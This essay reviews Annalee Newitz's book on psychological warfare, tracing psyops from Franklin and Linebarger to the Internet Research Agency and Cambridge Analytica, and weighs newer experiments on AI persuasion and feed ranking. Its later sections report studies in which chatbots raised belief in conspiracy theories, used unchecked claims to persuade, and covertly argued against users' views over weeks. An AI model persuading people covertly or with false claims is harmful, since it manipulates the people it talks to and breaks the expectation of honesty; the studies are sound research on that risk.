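# Annalee Newitz's Stories Are Weapons: psychological warfare, social media and algorithmic targeting

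## What does the book argue, and what does it count as a psyop?

*Stories Are Weapons: Psychological Warfare and the American Mind*, published by W. W. Norton in June 2024, is a history of propaganda in the United States by the journalist and novelist Annalee Newitz. It argues that Americans have taken up techniques their military developed against foreign enemies and now use them on one another. Newitz, who uses they/them pronouns, has covered science and technology since the late 1990s and spent 2004 and 2005 as a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

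Newitz told Knight Science Journalism (2024), a fellowship program at MIT, that they had planned to write only about the military until they found the same methods in domestic politics. The book has three parts. The first is a history of military psychological operations from the American Revolution to Russia's use of Facebook in 2016. The second covers fights among Americans over race and intelligence, LGBT students, and feminist stories. The last, "Disarmament," is about how such fights might end. Only the third chapter is devoted to social media, though the closing proposals return to it. Most of the other cases have little to do with computers.

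### Psychological warfare, psyops and propaganda

In a radio interview, Science Friday's *How Psychological Warfare Moved From Battlefields To Politics* (2024), Newitz defined psychological warfare as something a military, a state or a non-state armed group wages. They defined its smallest unit, the psyop (short for psychological operation), as a message meant to harm an enemy by lowering morale or causing confusion, with surrender as the eventual goal. Propaganda is a much wider category. In *How to turn a story into a deadly weapon*, an episode of Our Opinions Are Correct, the podcast they co-host, Newitz describes it as any story, image or advertisement intended to persuade people to change their behavior. Both a church and the Kardashians can make propaganda. Psyops differ in who sends them and in their connection to a military conflict.

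The US Defense Department's definition of a psyop, given in Siegel's *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (2026), also requires the activities to be directed at foreign countries, organizations or individuals.

Newitz also gave Knight Science Journalism a looser definition, in which a psyop demoralizes or injures an adversary with a mixture of lies and violent threats. Because this definition doesn't mention an army, Newitz can apply the word to domestic politics.

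In one military example from the Second World War, Japanese forces dropped leaflets on American troops in the Philippines, warning that venomous snakes were rampant in the jungle. The leaflets were made to look like US Army notices. Propagandists call this "black" propaganda, meaning material that hides its real source behind a false one. A soldier who picked one up would think his own army was warning him, and the warning was believable because the jungle did have snakes. If he took the leaflet to his commanding officer, the officer would truthfully deny that the Army had issued it. The soldier could take that denial for a cover-up, which would likely damage his trust in his officers. Newitz told Science Friday that the leaflet had created a conspiracy theory.

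The leaflet was supposed to work that way, but it is unclear how many soldiers it troubled. Newitz took the story from Paul Linebarger, the Army propagandist at the center of the book. In *Psychological Warfare*, Linebarger (1948) admitted that success in this field cannot be measured and often becomes known only months or years later.

### From Franklin's newspaper to Linebarger's handbook

The history begins with a fake newspaper that Benjamin Franklin produced during the Revolution. The review site Mal Warwick on Books dates it to 1782 and says it was meant to undermine the British public's faith in their government's tactics. But Newitz thinks an American style of psychological warfare really began in the nineteenth-century wars against Indigenous nations. A passage in Library of Congress' *Annalee Newitz and "Weaponized Stories" at the National Book Festival* (2024) traces the practice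 of combining propaganda and mythmaking with total war to those conflicts.

The central myth of those wars was the "last Indian," the idea that Indigenous peoples were dying out naturally to make way for settlers. James Fenimore Cooper's novel *The Last of the Mohicans* (1826) popularized it. In *Annalee Newitz on the sci-fi roots of the current "psyop" war* (Rosenberg, 2024), Newitz says the myth worked on two audiences. Settlers could buy land with a clear conscience if its owners had vanished. Indigenous people heard that they did not exist, which undermined their sense of who they were. Some responded with a story of their own through the Ghost Dance, a spiritual and political movement that spread among the Plains nations late in the nineteenth century. The movement, which the authorities outlawed, foretold a continent where the settlers were gone and the buffalo had returned.

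The War Department set up an office for psychological warfare during the First World War. According to the book's preface, published online as Newitz's *A History Of Turning Minds Into Battlegrounds*, Captain Heber Blankenhorn and his deputy, the journalist Walter Lippmann, ran a Propaganda Section that produced millions of leaflets for airplanes to drop on German troops. Lippmann came home worried, and argued in *Public Opinion* that propaganda and media manipulation were eroding democracy.

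Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations and a nephew of Sigmund Freud, read Lippmann and drew the opposite conclusion. *A Timely Look at Disinformation and Manipulation*, an excerpt from Newitz's first chapter, describes two of his campaigns. In 1929, when few women smoked in public, he was working for Lucky Strike. To link smoking with the desire for independence, he recruited New York debutantes to light "torches of freedom" in front of the press at the Easter parade. Women who cared about independence began to buy cigarettes. Some twenty years later he worked for United Fruit, which owned 42 percent of Guatemala's land. When President Jacobo Árbenz confiscated 210,000 uncultivated acres from the company, Bernays gave selected journalists reports of Communist plotting and Soviet-supplied weapons. A coup overthrew Árbenz in 1954, and documents declassified in 1997 showed that the CIA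 had trained and supplied the men who carried it out. Newitz credits Bernays's stories with preparing American opinion for the coup. CIA training and supplies more obviously explain why the coup itself succeeded.

Linebarger connects this world of publicity to the Army. Soon after the Second World War, he wrote that it had been a peculiar kind of advertising campaign, in which the enemy's alternatives to liking Americans were far worse. He particularly admired an operation from the last days of the war with Japan, when B-29s dropped leaflets with the text of the Japanese government's offer to surrender. Once ordinary people had read it, their leaders could hardly rouse them to keep fighting.

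He also wrote admired science fiction about a far-future empire under the name Cordwainer Smith. Newitz thinks his storytelling skill was crucial to his success with psyops, since both trades depend on building a world that an audience will believe in. The idea is attractive but hard to test. Most of the Cordwainer Smith stories came out after 1955, later than his war service and his handbook.

Accounts of Linebarger's career conflict, which affects how official his doctrine looks. Newitz's preface calls him a career military man, while their first chapter describes him as an academic and operative. The second description is closer. According to the Army special warfare school's *Distinguished Member of the Psychological Operations Regiment* (2026), he was a professor at Duke University from 1937 to 1946, rose to major during the war, then taught at Johns Hopkins and became a colonel in the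 Army Reserve. Scott McLemee's review in Inside Higher Ed gives the same sequence of universities.

The handbook's status is harder to establish. McLemee calls Linebarger the author of the original US Army manual on the subject, and Newitz writes that the book was originally a classified pamphlet for select Army personnel in 1948. There may have been an earlier restricted text, but the 1948 book was on open sale. Kriesberg's *Psychological Warfare* (1948), a review in a political science journal with the same title as the book, lists it at $3.50. Linebarger wrote in the acknowledgments that the work did not represent Army policy, and he printed his home address for readers with complaints. It is safest to call it a private textbook that professionals adopted. Rufus Phillips, a young CIA officer sent to help save South Vietnam in 1954, had no training beyond the book when he began designing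 psyops courses for its army.

### The weapons transfer

Newitz told listeners of Our Opinions Are Correct that their main argument is about a "weapons transfer" like the one that happened in policing. In the 1990s, federal programs made it cheap and easy for police departments to acquire unused military equipment, and weapons meant for combat zones ended up in American suburbs. Newitz argues that methods for demoralizing and misinforming an enemy have similarly moved since the Cold War into what Americans call culture wars, meaning political conflicts over identity and values. A military psyops instructor told Newitz that nobody is supposed to use these methods at home.

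Newitz gives three marks of a transferred weapon: scapegoating, deception and violent threats. Scapegoating means portraying a group of Americans as foreign adversaries. Deception usually takes something true out of context. Violent threats include threats of imprisonment, and in interviews Newitz extends them to the claim that some group should not exist. An argument over how to divide public money can be vitriolic and have none of these marks. A person told that they belong in jail for what they are has no position from which to negotiate, and Newitz considers this the point where democratic debate gives way to attack.

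Newitz's clearest case starts with the Lavender Scare of the 1950s, when the federal government fired workers it knew or suspected were gay. The government justified this by claiming that such people were un-American and would betray the country, which fits Newitz's definition of scapegoating. The deception was that gay people are criminals by nature and a menace to children. The threat was prosecution or the loss of a livelihood, which Newitz calls a form of social death.

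A groomer is an adult who prepares a child for sexual abuse, but Newitz told Rosenberg that politicians such as Ron DeSantis of Florida apply the word to LGBTQ people in general. Like the "last Indian," this accusation has two audiences. Straight people learn that they should keep LGBTQ colleagues out of any organization with children in it, and LGBTQ people learn to be afraid. Newitz reports that many queer teachers and librarians have received death threats and that some people have quit their jobs. Newitz thinks the goal is to make LGBTQ people unemployable.

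### Did anything move?

The 1950s and present-day accusations are clearly similar, and both share features with wartime propaganda, but this doesn't show that either came from the military. When a police department acquires an armored vehicle, a program, a delivery and a record show where it came from. Equivalent evidence for ideas would be people who learned propaganda techniques in the military and then used them on fellow citizens, or a domestic campaign that borrowed from a military manual.

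Newitz has good evidence of this kind, but much of it shows ideas moving from civilian life into the military. Lippmann was a journalist before he was a propagandist. Linebarger's generation took the idea of a target audience from the advertisers' target market, and the Army instructor who gave Newitz a class still taught psyops on the model of an ad campaign. Newitz acknowledges that the military learned from psychology, advertising and public relations. Some ideas also moved the other way. Lippmann's war work shaped *Public Opinion*, which shaped Bernays, and in recent years former intelligence officials have gone into political advertising, including at the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Techniques seem to have moved back and forth between the military and the persuasion business, rather than only out of the military.

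For the culture-war cases, the argument rests largely on resemblance. Newitz speaks of the "thumbprints" of psychological warfare on the campaigns against queer and trans people, and told Knight Science Journalism that there was no chemical or physical analysis to show how psyops had entered public discourse. That is fair, but historians would need names and documents to establish the link. The dates are also a problem in the groomer case. Newitz traces the accusation to the 1930s, when J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, promoted the figure of the "sex criminal." That was before Linebarger's handbook and well before 1951, when the Army first gave psychological warfare a standing organization in peacetime. Cold War doctrine therefore cannot have supplied the charge of criminality, though it may have sharpened the charge of disloyalty.

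The three marks do not settle the question of origin either, because they fit military psyops rather poorly. The snake leaflet deceived its readers but scapegoated no one, and it threatened them only with wild animals. The surrender leaflets over Japan told the truth. McLemee points out in Inside Higher Ed that wartime radio often broadcast accurate news of defeats that the other side had suppressed, because the truth could be demoralizing. People have also long called their neighbors traitors and criminals without any military involvement. Linebarger thought propaganda was as old as mankind. If he was right, a modern smear and a modern leaflet could resemble each other because both descend from older propaganda.

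The marks are more useful as a test of whether political speech has turned into an attack. That test doesn't require proof of a transfer, only that the military forbids its own specialists to treat Americans this way and that some politicians do it anyway. Newitz's history complicates even this use. The United States fought the Indian Wars over land it was absorbing, against peoples it would later govern, so the distinction between foreign enemy and fellow citizen was weak from the start.

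### Is everything a psyop?

The reviewer at Mal Warwick on Books complains that Newitz appears to conflate psychological warfare, propaganda, advertising and conspiracy theories. He finds it a little strange to cover Franklin's newspaper, cigarettes, brainwashing and QAnon together, but thinks the book succeeds as a narrower history of American psychological warfare.

Newitz's definitions do allow a reply. Newitz says in the preface that advertising and psyops lie on a continuum, but a continuum can have distinguishable ends. The Lucky Strike campaign was propaganda because it aimed to change behavior and had no enemy. The Guatemala campaign used similar skills alongside a covert operation against a government, so it is much closer to a psyop. A conspiracy theory can be the product of a psyop, as with the snakes, without being one itself.

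But Newitz does not keep to these definitions. They call *The Last of the Mohicans* a psyop, though Cooper was a novelist and no army commissioned him. They told Science Friday that the psychologist William Moulton Marston also intended his comic-book heroine Wonder Woman as a psyop. Marston himself called her "psychological propaganda for the new type of woman," in a phrase the Library of Congress quotes. Wonder Woman counts as propaganda by Newitz's own account, because she was meant to give women hope and had no enemy to demoralize. Warwick's objection therefore holds more against the book's usage than against its definitions.

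Loose use of the word "psyop" has since become common. Kaur reported for CNN in August 2026 (*To Silicon Valley, anything could be a 'psyop'*) that the venture capitalist Garry Tan had called public opposition to AI data centers "a documented psyop." A RAND analyst told her that the word is now shorthand for "information I don't trust." There is some evidence that China, Russia and Iran have tried to exploit the opposition, with unclear effect, but residents also have ordinary complaints about noise and electricity bills. Treating those residents as instruments of a foreign power comes close to the first of Newitz's three marks.

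## How does the book say psyops reached social media, and did those campaigns work?

The book's third chapter, "Advertisements for Disenfranchisement," is about two organizations that used Facebook to influence American voters in the 2010s. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company, and Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that worked for American politicians. Newitz told Rosenberg that most readers would already know about these campaigns. Newitz wanted to point out that much of the Russian propaganda took the form of Facebook ads, which connects it to Bernays and the other publicists who went into psychological warfare.

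### The Internet Research Agency

The agency operated from St. Petersburg and once belonged to Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also led the Wagner mercenary group. It employed hundreds of young Russians to run social media campaigns under false identities. An account published by the Social Science Research Council describes one alias, "Helen Christopherson," who offered to advertise a protest in Washington, D.C. She had about $80 in a Facebook ad account and expected to reach about 10,000 people, but the ads reached as many as 58,000.

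The chapter's best-known example comes from Houston in 2016, and The New Republic's *The Weaponization of Storytelling* summarizes it most fully. The agency set up two Facebook groups, Heart of Texas and United Muslims of America, and used the site's algorithms to increase their membership. It then announced a protest against a Houston Islamic center as Heart of Texas, followed by a counterprotest as United Muslims of America.

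The agency found people who already had strong feelings about Islam in Texas and gave them a reason to confront one another. It didn't have to change anyone's mind in either group. Each side could then take the other's presence as proof of a threat.

The agency wanted Black voters to stay at home. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *'Weaponized Ad Technology'* describes research by Young Mie Kim, a professor there, who found that the agency used Facebook's ad system to identify nonwhite voters and then tried to discourage them from voting. According to The New Republic, the agency told supporters of the Black Lives Matter protests that neither party could do anything to rein in police violence. Many Americans sincerely held that opinion, which made it useful in a disguised campaign.

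Newitz writes in the preface that Russian operatives reached over 126 million Americans on Facebook. This overstates what the company reported. According to *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), Facebook's figure was for users who could have seen Russian content over two years, so the number who read any of it must be lower.

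### Persuasion and confusion

Newitz thinks Russian and American psyops have different aims. The Army instructor who taught Newitz said Russian psyops were all about *maskirovka*, a Russian military term for deception, which he translated as "baffling people with bullshit." American operators want to win people over. They have mostly used leaflets and loudspeakers, with mixed results. The New Republic's reviewer takes from the book that American persuasion worked best when money came with it, as under the Marshall Plan. In Iraq, the military never had enough money to pay for the homes and infrastructure it had damaged.

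The book explains the difference with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea of a legitimation crisis, in which people no longer believe that their institutions have any right to authority. Newitz also applies the term to a public that can no longer agree on basic facts. Newitz writes that such a crisis is "the last thing" the US military wants, because people who think no government can be legitimate cannot be persuaded to support America's. A Russian operator doesn't have this problem and can flood social media with contradictory claims until people give up on finding out what is true. Ruth Emrys Gordon, a disinformation researcher and novelist, told Newitz that it is hard to make people believe things but easy to make them "unsure and confused."

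This distinction is helpful, but the agency's work doesn't fit it very well. Heart of Texas and United Muslims of America each gave their members a consistent story, and only someone who knew that the same people ran both groups could see the contradiction. The messages to Black voters also had a definite purpose. Confusion isn't an especially Russian tactic, either. In the preface, Newitz describes it as an insight that benefited the young United States.

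### Cambridge Analytica

The chapter also goes back to 1943, when three researchers at Berkeley devised a personality test called the F-scale to measure how likely a person was to become a fascist. They later worked with the philosopher Theodor Adorno, a refugee from Nazi Germany, on *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950). *What Cambridge Analytica did in the 2014 and 2016 U.S. elections* (2024), a reader's summary that quotes the chapter at length, shows how Newitz connects the F-scale to Facebook. Cambridge Analytica gave an online personality test that "contained elements of the F-Scale." The firm wanted to find people with authoritarian leanings and win their votes, whereas Adorno and his colleagues had wanted to understand such people in order to prevent fascism.

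Cambridge Analytica was a subsidiary of Strategic Communication Laboratories (SCL) for elections in Britain and the United States. SCL's founder, Nigel Oakes, came from advertising. The company had run influence campaigns in countries such as Libya, Syria and Iran, and its clients included Britain's Ministry of Defence.

About 270,000 people took the test. Facebook then let apps collect information about their users' friends as well, so the firm obtained data on 87 million accounts. Nearly all of these people had never taken the test, so the firm had to infer their personalities from their data. It was looking for latent authoritarians and for people with the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and lack of concern for others.

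Ads then drew such people to Facebook pages where the firm tested messages on them. One message that worked played on the fear of being laughed at for mispronouncing an "ethnic" name. Once a group had converged on a message, Newitz writes, operatives encouraged its members to meet in a local bar or coffee shop and swap conspiracy theories. As in Houston, the campaign used ads to bring people together in person. Christopher Wylie, the employee who exposed the project, called it a psychological warfare tool for Steve Bannon, the Trump adviser. The firm also ran what it called a "voter disengagement" initiative aimed at African Americans.

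This case is the book's most direct example of military methods entering consumer technology. Newitz can argue only that the campaigns against gay teachers resembled military methods, but here a company that had run influence campaigns abroad set up a subsidiary to do similar work on American voters, using a personality quiz and Facebook's ad system. PopMatters' *The Art of Psychological Warfare* describes the case as the book's bridge between military and cultural psyops. Still, Oakes worked in advertising before he became a contractor, the quiz came from academic psychology, and Facebook had built its ad system to sell things. The military contribution may have been mainly experience and a willingness to treat voters as targets.

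### What could the firm actually do?

Two otherwise very different critics think the book accepts Cambridge Analytica's claims about itself. Geoff Shullenberger argues in the Washington Examiner's *A propagandistic history of propaganda* that much of the excitement about the firm arose because it oversold "dubious and unproven techniques." He thinks the story appealed to journalists because it explained Trump's victory as the result of a plot. Simon McNeil, writing in Typebar Magazine, says the firm exaggerated its targeting algorithms and fabricated research, and that Newitz leaves this out.

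The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, examined the firm's own records, including 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) confirmed that the firm had obtained Facebook-derived data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic. The firm combined this with commercial data it had bought, mainly about millions of US voters, which by one estimate came to over 130 billion data points. But it had built its models mostly with "off the shelf" analytical tools, and some of its staff were worried about their leaders' public statements on how much influence they had.

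This supports the charge of overselling, but it doesn't show that the ads failed. Ordinary tools can work, and the regulator was investigating the use of personal data, not the effect on votes. The letter also didn't clear the firm, despite headlines such as the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020). The regulator had prosecuted SCL's elections company for ignoring an enforcement notice. It also found data practices so poor that they would likely have led to further action if the firm had kept trading. A former member of the parliamentary committee complained in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) that the letter was too narrow. It left out, for example, a Channel 4 News report on the Trump campaign's attempts to deter African Americans from voting.

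The dates cast doubt on the claim, in the reader's summary of the chapter, that Trump adopted "make America great again" because it did well in Cambridge Analytica's tests. Ronald Reagan campaigned on nearly the same words in 1980, and Trump applied to trademark the slogan in 2012, before the firm existed. The firm may have found that the slogan was popular, but Trump already knew of it.

### Russian accounts and Black turnout

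There is better evidence about the Russian campaign, at least on Twitter. Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts in their timelines, so they could check whether people who had more Russian posts there changed their views more than others did.

Most respondents were exposed to few posts from the Russian accounts, and 1 percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of all exposure. In the last month before the election, the average respondent's timeline had about 4 posts a day from those accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, most of whom presumably intended to vote for Trump anyway, were exposed to roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes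 in attitudes, polarization or voting.

Eady and colleagues studied Twitter, so their result doesn't show what happened in Facebook groups like the ones in Houston. One percent of their sample is only about fifteen people, too few to show what heavy exposure does to someone. A survey of timelines would also miss indirect routes. The chapter describes one that began when Russian military intelligence stole the emails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign, and searched them for anything useful. This led to the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, which spread far beyond Russian accounts.

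Newitz observes that 2016 brought "the first decline in Black voter turnout in twenty years." The reader's summary takes this as a sign that the voter-disengagement strategy worked, but other explanations fit the timing at least as well. Barack Obama, the first Black president, was on the ballot in 2008 and 2012 but not in 2016, so some decline was likely even without a psyop. It was also the first presidential election since the Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act in 2013. To attribute the decline to Cambridge Analytica or the Russians, one would need to compare Black voters who saw their messages with similar voters who didn't, and a national turnout figure doesn't separate the two groups. The attempt to keep people from voting is well documented, and it was bad whether or not it worked.

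In the first paragraph of the preface, Newitz calls the psychological damage of this kind of war "impossible to measure, impossible to prove." McNeil objects that the book therefore makes no effort to show that any campaign had an effect on anyone. He says it shows that people saw propaganda and assumes that this means the propaganda worked. The objection is mostly right about chapter 3. Newitz's remark is about emotional harm, and it is hard to trace a person's fear or despair to particular messages. Votes and opinions are easier to measure, and evidence could support or undermine Newitz's point about turnout.

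### Newer experiments on targeting and AI

Since the book came out, researchers have used AI chatbots to test some of its assumptions about persuasion. The results count against the idea that persuading voters depends on profiling their personalities. Argyle (2025) tested four kinds of AI persuasion and found that all of them changed attitudes, but found no evidence that microtargeting was much more effective than a single generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers a much larger British study, with more than 42,000 participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, notes that tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics did little in that study, while filling them with facts made them much more persuasive.

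These experiments tested only half of Cambridge Analytica's plan, which was to adapt messages to their audience. The firm also used profiles to decide whom to approach. Finding the few people who will turn up at a coffee shop could be worthwhile even if everyone gets the same message.

AI has become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite debaters and professional canvassers in a series of experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared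 with about 7 pence for canvassers with professional fundraising experience.

The AI seems to have won because it wrote more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the debaters disappeared.

Newitz thinks propaganda works because a good story engages people's emotions. An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues casts some doubt on this, because human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But the experiment used chats about British policy, which are very different from a century of myths about the frontier, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a novel like *The Last of the Mohicans*.

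Claims did not have to be true to persuade people, which is closer to Newitz's picture. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked nearly 4,000 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Chatbots could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. But corrections afterward reversed the increase, and instructing the model to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

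These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An election campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before they voted, or contact them repeatedly.

Persuading people without their noticing is harder still. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. The comparison with Russia's campaign is loose,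 because the agency expressed its opinions openly while hiding who was speaking. But the experiment is evidence against the fear that hidden influence must be powerful.

Outside experiments, people can also ignore the message. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. This may be why the Houston groups are still the most impressive case in the chapter, since their members had already volunteered their attention and the agency didn't need to change their views. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that US campaigns tried AI text messages in the 2026 midterms, sometimes for persuasion. But in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for real-world effects of persuasive AI and found no evidence of any.

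Newitz said little about AI in 2024, and focused more on confusion than persuasion. They told Science Friday that with so many AI-generated messages on social media, no one could be sure whether they were talking to a person or a bot, or whether a picture was real. They compared this to the Soviet habit of putting out so many untrustworthy messages that people lost their sense of what was real. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* offers some indirect support. The experiment tested whether chatbots could strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The chatbots consistently made people less confident, for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could make anyone more confident. Being less sure about housing policy is far less serious than a legitimation crisis, and is sometimes a good thing, but the result fits Gordon's remark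 that doubt is easier to produce than belief.

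## What does the book say about technology companies' power, and what would it have them do?

The Internet Research Agency and Cambridge Analytica both relied on tools Facebook had built for advertisers and app developers. Newitz holds the platforms responsible for spreading weaponized stories and for ignoring people who warned them about it. In a review also titled *Stories Are Weapons*, Dery (2024) says Newitz repeatedly describes companies that refused to take psychological warfare seriously and were dismissive or even hostile when their own watchdogs warned them.

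Dery thinks the book leaves out the reasons for this behavior. He finds Newitz "strangely silent" about the beliefs of technology leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, which he describes as free-market fundamentalism, hostility to government and devotion to profit. This surprises him because Newitz used to write a column for a Silicon Valley newspaper and sat on the board of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. McNeil makes the related complaint that the book mentions class only once, in passing, and identifies hardly anyone except Russia who benefits from the propaganda.

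The omission matters because the right remedy depends on why the companies ignored the warnings. If managers didn't understand the threat, better-trained staff could help. If they understood it but divisive posts were good for business, they would overrule those staff whenever the advice cost money. Most of the book's technical proposals are better suited to managers who didn't understand the threat.

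### How much can a feed change what people think?

A platform's most direct power over its users is feed ranking, the automated ordering of posts that determines what each user sees. In 2023, academics working with Meta reported that showing Facebook or Instagram users chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts or less content from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on their political attitudes around the 2020 election.

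Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a possible reason. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to use only its algorithmic feed or only its chronological one for about seven weeks. People who gave up the algorithm didn't change their political views. But about a quarter of participants had previously used the chronological feed, and those who switched from it to the algorithm moved to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all the policy and news questions, the shift was a small 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change.

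The algorithm showed people posts from news organizations 58 percent less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27 percent more often. Users who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and sees their posts, which would explain why turning it off does so little. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports another experiment that supports the idea that it matters whom people follow. Young adults who had an incentive to follow progressive-minded video creators during the 2024 campaign moved to the left on policy.

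The X result rests on about 1,200 people who had chosen an unusual setting, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effect also seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar conservative tilt under the owners before Musk, who had bought the company the year before the study. This weakens the case for attributing the tilt to Musk, which would have supported Dery. The posts the algorithm chose had nearly five times as many likes on average, so a system that ranked posts by popularity alone might have produced much of the effect.

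In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied posts closer to Newitz's weaponized stories. A language model marked political posts on X that had at least four of eight traits, such as hostility toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. For a week during the 2024 campaign, a browser extension pushed the marked posts down in some volunteers' feeds and added more of them to others.

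The 1,256 people who finished the study rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer marked posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice these estimates. Still, many of the marked posts presented fellow citizens as enemies, which is what Newitz thinks a culture-war psyop does. The study is better evidence for the book's concern than anything in its chapter on Facebook, and it suggests Newitz gave up too early on measuring the damage.

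The longest of these experiments, described in Stray, Baker and colleagues' *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), spent six months testing five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. Taken together, the rankings reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Two of the rankings had a clear effect individually. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added news from credible outlets with a range of politics. The researchers found no change in support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

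The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still had their usual feeds on their phones, and the effect might be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. But the best current estimate is that feed ranking shifts a typical user's political feelings slightly, which is much less than the control over minds that "psyop" suggests. Still, few others have this kind of power, since a platform can apply it to all its users for years.

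### Disarm, demobilize, reintegrate

The book's proposals follow a sequence that United Nations peacekeepers use after a war. Fighters give up their weapons, then disband their units, and finally return to civilian life. Newitz said on Our Opinions Are Correct that people should ask the same questions about a culture war as about any other war, including on what terms it will end.

It isn't always clear which proposal belongs to which stage. PopMatters treats the recovery of lost history as disarmament, but in a passage Rosenberg quotes, Newitz makes "rebuilding our history" part of reintegration. The analogy also has a more basic problem, because peacekeepers usually begin disarmament after the two sides have agreed to stop fighting, and no such agreement exists in American politics.

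The first technical measure is to detect influence campaigns automatically. McNeil says the book relies on a study by Meysam Alizadeh of Princeton, who trained an AI system on posts from foreign propaganda campaigns and on ordinary political posts. McNeil reports that the system could then identify the propaganda with 74 to 92 percent success. McNeil expects such tools to become less reliable as AI systems write more of the material the tools learn from.

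Even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms, because foreign propaganda is rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts came from a foreign campaign and the detector classified 90 percent of each kind correctly, it would catch 90 of the foreign posts but also flag 990 posts by ordinary people. About eleven of every twelve flagged posts would be false alarms. A platform could use such a detector to decide which posts to examine, but it would be unwise to delete posts based on the detector alone.

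This is a good argument for Newitz's next proposal, to have people investigate. The model is the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington, the analysis firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council who tracked rumors about voting in 2020. Renée DiResta, who helped lead it, describes the process in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). Analysts, most of them undergraduates, opened a "ticket" for each rumor in ordinary project-management software. Outsiders could send in tips, and the group invited both the Democratic and Republican national committees to do so. If a post seemed to significantly violate a platform's own election rules, the group sometimes sent the ticket to that platform.

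DiResta says the platforms took no action about two-thirds of the time. When they did act, they mostly added a label, and nearly everything they removed was a violent threat, a phishing attempt or a fake official account. She was a defendant in a lawsuit over this work, so she has an interest in how it looks. But if her figures are right, the tickets had a fairly modest effect on what people saw. McNeil points out that the book has no evidence that they affected what the public believed. Newitz writes only that the group's final report will "hopefully" help people interrupt the next campaign.

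Newitz also wants platforms to employ "first responders," moderators who can spot and contain propaganda outbreaks early. Newitz told Rosenberg that these moderators should label misinformation and prevent abuse so that nobody gets "mobbed and drowned out," whatever their politics. "Firebreaks," which The New Republic describes as technical features that slow the spread of weaponized information, would give the moderators time to work. The idea is sensible when the danger is immediate, such as a false report about a polling place on election day. It is less promising for changing political attitudes, because Meta users' attitudes stayed the same when they saw fewer reshared posts.

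### Smaller networks, an archive and a library

The later proposals require less of the big platforms. Newitz likes a fictional network in *A Half-Built Garden*, a novel by Ruthanna Emrys (the pen name of the disinformation researcher Ruth Emrys Gordon), where a debate about a watershed includes only the people who live in it or affect its health. Newitz told Rosenberg that the breakup of social media into smaller spaces is partly an attempt to find places where people can argue without lies and threats. PopMatters adds invitation-only spaces such as family group chats and workplace channels.

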